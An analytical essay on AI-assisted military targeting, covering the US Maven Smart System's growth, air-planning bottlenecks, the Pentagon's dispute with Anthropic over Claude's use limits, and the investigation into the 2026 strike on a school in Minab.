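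The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that the film confuses early estimates by intelligence officers with commanders' final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses had taken part in final authorisation. The directors say they also checked testimony against classified documents. Publishing the relevant parts of those documents, or naming the strike, would let others test the claim about 500 deaths.

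### Did the software make the bombing possible?

Ben Daniel argues that the IDF could not have killed on such a scale without AI. He cites a report that, about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. When told that the IDF did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." Two people familiar with the campaign told the Washington Post that the Gospel later refilled the target bank and let the bombing continue without pause.

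This is good evidence that political demand for more bombing came before the supply of targets and that the software helped to meet it, but weaker evidence that the bombing depended on AI. If the report of the conversation is accurate, Netanyahu was willing to bomb buildings without approved targets. The IDF could also have lowered its standards for targets that analysts found by hand. To separate the effects of political pressure and the software, investigators would need IDF records showing which strikes began with a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender, what score the IDF accepted that day, and what an analyst checked before the strike.

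## How the Maven Smart System spread through the US military

The Maven Smart System is software that US forces use to search images and intelligence reports for possible targets. Like Israel's Gospel, it finds things to attack, but it also handles much of the staff work that follows, including matching weapons to targets and sending orders to the units that will fire. The government owns the platform, and the American software company Palantir runs it. One Army headquarters first tested it in 2020, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it. Yet other US staffs still planned ammunition deliveries with local spreadsheets and produced their daily air orders with a program from the late 1990s.

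### From a satellite image to a fire order

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to have software label objects in drone video. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who had complained about the decline of wargaming, set it up and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built a platform that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals.

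Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher beside a wood. Image-recognition programs, trained on millions of labelled pictures, put a yellow box around the launcher as a possible target. Blue outlines on the same screen mark friendly troops and places that nobody may attack. An analyst checks other evidence, such as radio signals from the same spot, and decides whether the box contains a launcher. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapon and ammunition, perhaps a rocket battery 30 kilometres away. If the commander approves, Maven sends the fire order directly to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. Staff can also use Maven to record the damage afterwards.

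According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of a BBC report, Maven passed data to several language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The models helped to identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for senior officers.

Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that artillery staffs wanted such a system because they had no easy access to satellite images without Maven. They also had to manually collect data, match ammunition to targets and obtain permission to fire, with a chance of error at each stage.

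### A bad first test and years of exercises

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tried Maven in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the technology policy centre CSET, says the test did not go especially well. Some soldiers doubted that AI could help artillery, and one told Probasco's team that it didn't work.

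The corps kept going because its commander, General Michael Kurilla, wanted it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". He judged the project by whether targeting became more efficient and did not hold the developers to a fixed list of features. This let Cukor and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artilleryman who led the corps' work, change direction when something failed. They tested Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

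Developers had about 90 days to improve the software before each new round of testing. Their engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, taught them to use Maven and noted what frustrated them, much as DART's programmers had worked with transport planners. When soldiers noticed that changing weather made an image-recognition program less accurate, they told the developers, who improved it. Soldiers also switched programs off when accuracy fell, which was prudent resistance to a specific, fixable fault.

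C4ISRNet reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps could pass a target to the firing unit in under a minute. But AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a "C".

The project also caused friction inside the Pentagon, because Maven had started as an intelligence programme and using it for artillery took money from work that intelligence officials had planned. At least 21 companies worked on it under contracts that let managers set new goals and replace suppliers quickly. This was the opposite of the Pentagon's approach in 1971, when it bought standard computers for WWMCCS. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the project had managed its contracts well, but told it to write down its methods so that others could copy them.

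### Counting Maven's users

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

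| Date | Users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 5,000 | Implied by a later report that use had quadrupled |
| May 2025 | 20,000 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol |

Early figures for the number of Maven users are uncertain. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told a House committee in 2024 that the system had "tens of thousands" of users. Sankar had a reason to cite a high number because he was urging Congress to provide more money, but he may simply have counted every account while Whitworth counted only active ones.

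The later growth had two obvious causes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Mazol linking it to Epic Fury, the American operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials were also pushing more units to use Maven. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own protected line in the multi-year budget, so it no longer depends on experimental funds. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the memorandum, adds that Feinberg moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts.

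The Marine Corps went further. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Corps made accounts available to authorised staff at every level of the commands covered. The number of users will therefore keep rising whether or not Maven helps all of them. Hours of use or decisions made with Maven would be better measures, because a user count could give a clerk who logs in once the same weight as an analyst who works in it all day.

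### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

Maven's supporters often say that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. In Probasco's original version, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history. By 2026 the claim was broader. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000, and they suggest that other kinds of planning could see similar gains.

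The corps' cell fired at practice targets in exercises, while the 2003 cell fought a war against an enemy who could hide, move or set out decoys. Probasco does not say how many targets each cell processed, how long it took or how many it got wrong. She thought it inappropriate to publish details of Maven's use because the system was in service. Satellites and communications had also improved since 2003, so some of the gain would have come without Maven.

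The two totals may also count different kinds of people. Suppose the 2003 cell had 100 members and 1,900 supporters elsewhere, while the corps' cell of 20 relied on 180 engineers, contractors and satellite analysts. Counting supporters in both cases would give 2,000 people for the 2003 cell and 200 for the corps' cell. All the numbers in this example except the 20 and the 2,000 are invented.

| People counted | 2003 | With Maven | Ratio |
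|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the cell | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Members and supporters | 2,000 | 200 | 10 to 1 |
| Supporters in 2003 only | 2,000 | 20 | 100 to 1 |

All three ratios describe the same two teams, but the last one compares the whole 2003 team with only the visible part of the later one. To measure Maven's effect, the Army could give two equally experienced staffs the same targets and decoys, let only one use Maven, and count everyone who helped. It would also have to count mistakes, since a staff can always work faster by checking less.

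Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a different claim from Sankar, who said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If those 50 people worked eight hours a day for ten days, they spent 4,000 hours, so he is claiming a thousandfold gain rather than a hundredfold one. Sankar sells the system, and he gave no evidence that the two plans were equally good.

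The war with Iran is better evidence that Maven can support targeting on a large scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that it helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. But his figure, like the Israeli figures, measures output, and one American strike hit a school in Minab. Maven very likely saves a great deal of labour, since it removes retyping and searches images faster than people can, but nobody has published enough evidence to show that it saves 99 per cent.

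The error rate matters more because Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and took each decision alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An analyst could dismiss an obvious lorry in that time but could hardly check whether a building had become a school.

### Ammunition and the owners of data

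A faster artillery staff uses ammunition faster, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how the Army resupplies its guns. Planners forecast what each unit will fire, find out what it has left, order more and arrange the transport. Maven already holds the list of targets, which covers much of the forecast. The other steps depend largely on emails, spreadsheets and status reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

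In an invented example, Maven shows that a rocket battery will fire 40 rockets tomorrow. The latest report gives its stock as 60, so the planner sends no more. But the report is 18 hours old, and the battery has since fired 35 rockets. It has only 25 left, 15 fewer than it needs. A better scheduling program would make the same mistake because it would use the same outdated stock figure.

The missing information usually exists somewhere. A depot keeps records of its stock, and an air squadron keeps records of which pilots are qualified to use a certain missile. Each is a data owner, a unit or office that holds a set of records and controls who may use them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that owners worry that outsiders will misread the records, miss their limitations or find errors in them. They consider these worries reasonable but think owners should help design the shared system instead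 of withholding the data.

The first and third worries need different remedies. An owner who fears misuse can attach a note explaining that "available" means after six hours of maintenance. A note will not help an owner who fears exposure, because that owner may have something to hide. The false readiness reports that Air Force auditors found in 1978 suggest that this is a real possibility. Commanders are also less likely to share honest figures if their superiors use those figures to rank units.

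For about 20 years, the Pentagon has been ordering its offices to share data. Its 2006 defence review called for common standards, and a deputy secretary issued another order in 2021. Offices now share intelligence and the locations of friendly units much more quickly, so the orders had some effect. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found relatively little progress in sharing data on ammunition, spare parts, drivers and pilots' qualifications. Stanley, who had reason to praise his department, said in September 2026 that it was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply records.

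Small units also have little incentive to keep their records in a shared format. If a squadron spends a day a week on this, most of the benefit goes to planners at a distant headquarters. The services had the same problem with the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) in the 1970s. Paying for a data clerk in each squadron might achieve more than another order to use the shared format.

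### Why an air strike takes three days to plan

Air planners face a larger version of the same problem. An air operations centre plans each day's flights through the joint air tasking cycle, which has overlapping stages and starts 72 hours before the first aircraft takes off.

| Hours before flying | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into aims for the air campaign | Air operations directive |
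| 60 to 36 | Propose and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign aircraft, crews and tankers | Master air attack plan |
| 18 to 12 | Set call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Air tasking order |

The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and an Air Force manual repeated it in 2024. A few aircraft stand ready for urgent targets, but they cannot handle dozens at once. One of the CSET study's authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly get frustrated that he could not move a couple of dozen known targets into the next day's plan.

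Such changes are hard because they affect many other flights. If a planner sends two bombers to a new target, the bombers may need a different tanker, and that tanker may already be due to refuel four fighters. The fighters could then arrive late to protect a third group of aircraft. A program can trace these effects in minutes, and parcel companies use similar programs to reroute deliveries all day.

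Planners have mostly built the target list in spreadsheets and presentation slides. Officers at nearly every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco contacted joked that Microsoft Office was their main weapon system. Because commands work on separate copies, one may learn that a building is protected and remove it while another's list still includes it. This method endangers civilians, so refusing new software is not necessarily the cautious choice.

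Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut the time needed to assign aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours. If that time fell from 15 hours to 3 and nothing else changed, the cycle would still take 60 hours. They expect savings in other stages too, but the system they describe does not exist, and their figure for the present delay draws on a 2005 dissertation. They also think choosing weapons still needs experienced people. Crews would still need time to study their orders and load their aircraft.

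### The upgrade that failed and the tool that replaced a whiteboard

The Air Force still writes its air tasking orders with the Theater Battle Management Core System, which Lockheed Martin built in the late 1990s. The service tried to modernise its air operations centres with a large upgrade called AOC 10.2, but cancelled it in July 2017. The estimated development cost had risen from $374 million to $745 million, and the work was about three years late.

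A much smaller project succeeded that year. At the air operations centre in Qatar, officers had been planning aerial refuelling on a whiteboard, moving markers by hand to match tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel. The Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley brought in programmers from the company Pivotal, who worked with the planners to build a replacement in about four months. The program checked whether each tanker had enough fuel and would be in the right place at the right time. Officials said the better plans saved up to about $1 million a week. That estimate came from people promoting the new approach, but planners did use the tool, whereas they never used AOC 10.2.

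This work led the Air Force to set up its own software unit, Kessel Run. The unit has since built programs meant to replace the old order-writing system, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found them in use at selected centres. But in 2026, nine years after the whiteboard tool, the old system was still producing the orders. A refuelling tool can replace one whiteboard without affecting anyone else, but a program that writes the orders has to work for every squadron, tanker crew and allied air force that reads them.

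The old system's budget and contractors help to keep it in use, but caution is also justified because a mistake in an air tasking order could put two aircraft in the same piece of sky. The Air Force therefore cannot switch systems and fix the faults later. It could run both systems on the same day's flights and compare the orders before relying on the new one.

According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Maven may eventually be hard to replace when something better appears, because its new budget status protects it and it has 100,000 users.

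### Orders to move faster and fewer testers

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the department's adoption of AI. He ordered every part of the department to keep catalogues of its data and make them accessible to others, and he told the chief AI office to enforce this. He also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI.

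There is a good case for using such pressure to make units share data. Politer orders had failed for 20 years, and units that kept pilots' qualifications in private files had little reason to change. The general preference for speed is harder to defend, because the harm an error does depends on the task. If a program misplaces a pallet of ammunition, a driver can go back for it, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

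Hegseth had already weakened one of the department's checks on new systems. In May 2025 he cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth said the office duplicated other offices' work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Critics, including the Democratic senator Jack Reed, said the cuts would leave troops with equipment that nobody had properly tested.

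People outside that office also tested the system. During the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a company called MORSE tested Maven's programs continuously and soldiers reported faults directly. This kind of testing finds problems quickly, but a tester working inside a project has less freedom to tell Congress that the project is failing. The cuts left fewer independent people to look for faults in Maven just as its use was growing fastest, though no public evidence links the cuts to a particular fault.

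### The dispute over Claude

The US government had used Anthropic's models since 2024, including for classified work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, with Claude running inside Maven.

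Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. It allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude in their defence work, which went much further than ending its own contract. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

The Pentagon's case is that a commander must be able to rely on a tool during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon gave the appeals court evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a fight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court thought Anthropic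 could influence the model through training and updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after delivery. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals that the court cited.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, described Anthropic's restrictions as much wider than the two the company emphasised. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. If so, a weapons manufacturer could not safely build its work around Claude.

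Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. It also said that the law under which it later lost was meant for suppliers with hostile intentions, and that nobody had shown it had any. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the Pentagon's reading of the law would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic added that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They point out in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal decision, and they call the later reasons a pretext.

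Each side has a strong argument about a different question. The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a model that might refuse a lawful order, and it could have tested how often Claude did so and bought another model. The risk of refusal would not by itself justify restricting every contractor. The order of events supports the former officials, as does the Pentagon's continued use of Claude in a war for seven months after calling it a danger. But removing Claude at once might have disrupted operations, which is why Hegseth had allowed six months.

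Staff were reluctant to give Claude up. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that they were still using it for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran in late September, about a month after the deadline. The BBC's sources called it a critical tool for sorting information. But Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He named models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the replacements. Palantir benefits if customers believe they can change models easily. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at CSET, thought the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play". The Pentagon has not published a comparison of analysts' speed and errors before and after the change, which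 would help show whether the change affected their work.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful and had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation alone allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding the company. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

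Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. In his interview the same day, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses, which leaves open whether it still uses Claude for other tasks.

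## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main US target database still classified it as military. Staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had loaded the site into the Maven software, and some of them reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. It is still disputed whether the software contributed to the deaths or people would have made the same mistake without it.

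The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper's 11 March report gave the highest published death toll. Just Security and Livingstone (2026) gave somewhat lower tolls in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gave the two lowest.

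| Source of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given |
| Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Scores" |

The lower figures are probably more accurate, because the prosecutor broke the total down into pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and others, whereas the highest total dates from the first two weeks.

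### How a school stayed on the target list

Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the school had its own entrances by 2017 and that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also labelled on Google Maps and had a website, which The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

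The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, had classified the building when it still belonged to the base. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains why such notes get lost. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing faults. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the American target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the Pentagon had known for a decade that its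 records could be badly out of date.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which show playground markings that should also have been visible in 2019. Either the image was older than reported or the person examining it did not recognise a school.

American doctrine includes target vetting, a step designed to catch such errors by checking the underlying intelligence, as Israeli analysts were supposed to do. A lawyer or weapons specialist can work carefully on a target while assuming that the record identifies the building correctly, and vetting tests that assumption. Vetting is optional, and although Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the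 Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career. The armed forces had spent two decades on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. That shortage could have weakened the checks on old records even if the Pentagon had never bought Maven.

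### Fewer checkers and a thousand targets

The Pentagon had recently removed another group of people who might have noticed the school. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian deaths, which called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site.

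Ten people might have been enough for a basic check. Suppose the team had five working days to look at 1,000 targets.

| Team | Targets per person per day | Time per target in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 20 | 24 minutes |
| One person | 200 | 2.4 minutes |

In 24 minutes, a person could look up a building on a public map and compare two satellite images, so the staff cuts could have mattered even under a tight deadline. The old team might still not have found the school, because commanders might not have sent it the whole list or waited for its answer.

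Planners had a tight deadline. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last days before the war, and it matches the Bloomberg investigation. Officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finish checking targets. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

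Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the Minab site. According to the officials, confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. Some Central Command staff had also relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Slovenian news site 24ur.com notes in *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* that it is unclear why they expected it to do so. No published account establishes that Maven selected the school on its own or ordered the strike.

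### What rests on unnamed officials

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check the building's history. The claims about what happened inside Central Command are much harder to verify, because they come mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. NDTV, The New Indian Express, 24ur.com and Hindustan Times retell the Bloomberg account, so they do not independently confirm it.

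CNN's sources described a more serious failure. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports their claim that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, some people knew that the records might be wrong, and the reviewers' confidence is a poor excuse. Both accounts could be true if the commanders who saw the warnings did not pass them on. The officials may also have had reasons to shift blame. An officer at Central Command would look better if a database or a contractor's software had failed, and an intelligence analyst would if commanders had ignored good warnings.

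The government has published very little that would settle the question. President Trump first blamed Iran. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike, and that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". In July Trump told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, and a senior official said that the United States does not target civilians.

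The investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into mistakes that went back years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Further investigation plausibly explains some delay, but the election date has nothing to do with finding the cause. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release. The journalist Jeremy Scahill told NPR in October that the United States had announced no compensation for the families (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

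By early July Central Command had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One of CNN's sources said the review could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the sites had been "obliterated". The agency's director later lost his job. If analysts connected this to the assessment, they had a strong reason not to volunteer bad news about Minab.

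### The UN mission's conclusion

In September a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council had set up in 2022 reported on the strike. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, rather than at the base next door, and had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness.

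The finding about verification is well supported, because the school was visible in satellite images and easy to find online. Recklessness is harder to establish, because it requires that the people responsible knew of a substantial risk that they were hitting a civilian building and went ahead anyway. An analyst's note that never reached them could not have given them that knowledge, but the warnings that CNN's sources described could have. The mission asked Washington for information and got no reply, so it did not hear the American side. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission is not a court, but it is hard to dismiss as a supporter of Tehran, because it also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report.

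The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, states that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts do not mention this. If it is correct, the old classification was only part of the problem, and investigators would also need to ask who supplied the intelligence and who checked it.

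### The same failure in Belgrade

The United States bombed the wrong building because of bad records long before it had Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold arms.

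George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. An officer had the street address of the arms agency and estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for targeting a bomb. Reviewers then checked the position against military and intelligence databases. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases had its new location, so the reviewers found nothing wrong. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the American explanation.

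The mistake in Minab was already in the database, whereas in Belgrade an officer made a new one that the databases failed to expose. But in both cases a series of reviewers relied on the same faulty records, and someone who had noticed a problem could not get the target removed.

The Belgrade strike shows that such an error can happen without AI or an unusually fast campaign. NATO put targets through many human reviews and hit roughly 900 in 78 days, or about 12 a day, compared with more than 1,000 on the first day of the war with Iran. But two cases cannot show how often each process fails. Software might have made such errors more common, or it might have lowered the error rate per target while commanders attacked so many more targets that the total number of errors still rose.

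### Volume, pace and the number of errors

A simple formula separates these possibilities:

expected errors = targets × share of bad records × share missed by review

"Expected" here means the average number over many similar campaigns. In an invented example, a command starts with 1,000 targets, 1 per cent of its records are badly wrong, and reviewers miss 10 per cent of the bad records.

| Situation | Targets | Bad records | Missed by review | Expected errors |
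|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| Three times as many targets | 3,000 | 1% | 10% | 3 |
| Weaker review | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 4 |
| More targets and weaker review | 3,000 | 1% | 40% | 12 |
| The same, but with better records | 3,000 | 0.25% | 40% | 3 |

Tripling the number of targets triples the errors, and quadrupling the share that reviewers miss quadruples them, so the two together produce twelve times as many. They usually happen together, because a staff of fixed size has less time for each target when the list grows. Cleaning up the records would bring the total back down to 3 without slowing the campaign, which is a strong argument for finishing the replacement database.

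Five rounds of review may be little better than one if the reviewers all rely on the same source. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 40 per cent of bad records. If they use separate sources, the chance that all five miss the same bad record is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, and the formula gives about 0.3 expected errors in the larger campaign instead of 12. If they all consult the same wrong entry, the last four may catch nothing more, leaving the figure at 12. During the false missile alarms of 1980, officers could check the warnings on their screens against radar and satellite data. The reviewers of the Minab site could have checked a public map, but no published account indicates that any of them did.

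Maven probably helped increase the number of targets, since it speeds up sorting intelligence and ranking targets, much as the Gospel did for the Israeli military. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The political demand for an overwhelming assault was a separate cause. With less capable software, the administration might have accepted a smaller attack or told the same staff to approve the list with even less checking.

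The number of targets may not explain the strike on the school. A shorter list might also have included it, because the compound was already in the database as a naval base, and planners had an obvious reason to attack naval bases early in a war with Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that the armed forces mostly use AI to find unknown or moving targets, not known fixed sites. Maven may therefore have done little to put the school on the list, even if it helped staff process the list quickly.

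### Who was supposed to check?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one and was unlikely to have come from new technology. By September, officials involved in the investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes. The later officials had seen more evidence, but the two groups may also have been describing different mistakes. The wrong classification was a human error that predated Maven, but staff could still have relied too much on Maven to catch it.

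Palantir, in a reply quoted by Hindustan Times, says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence. The company adds that no evidence points to an error by its software. The first point is reasonable if Palantir told users the same thing in its contract and training materials. A company that supplies a spreadsheet is not to blame when a customer types in the wrong figure. But Maven draws on so many sources that a user could easily assume it would detect a contradiction. If Palantir or Pentagon officials encouraged that belief, they share some responsibility even if the software worked as designed.

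The Central Command staff reportedly took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This differs from the usual description of automation bias, in which a person follows a computer's bad advice. A driver makes a similar mistake when he sees less reason to check his blind spot because he assumes the car will beep if a cyclist is there, though the car has no such sensor.

Misplaced trust in Maven is the most plausible way the software contributed to the strike, although there is little evidence for it. The officials have not said how many staff trusted it in this way, or whether any of them skipped a check as a result. Central Command could find out by comparing how long reviewers spent on each target with and without Maven, and how often they opened a source other than the database. The outdated record, the lack of an independent check and the rushed deadline are better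 documented, and together they could have led to the strike even if no one had trusted Maven too much.

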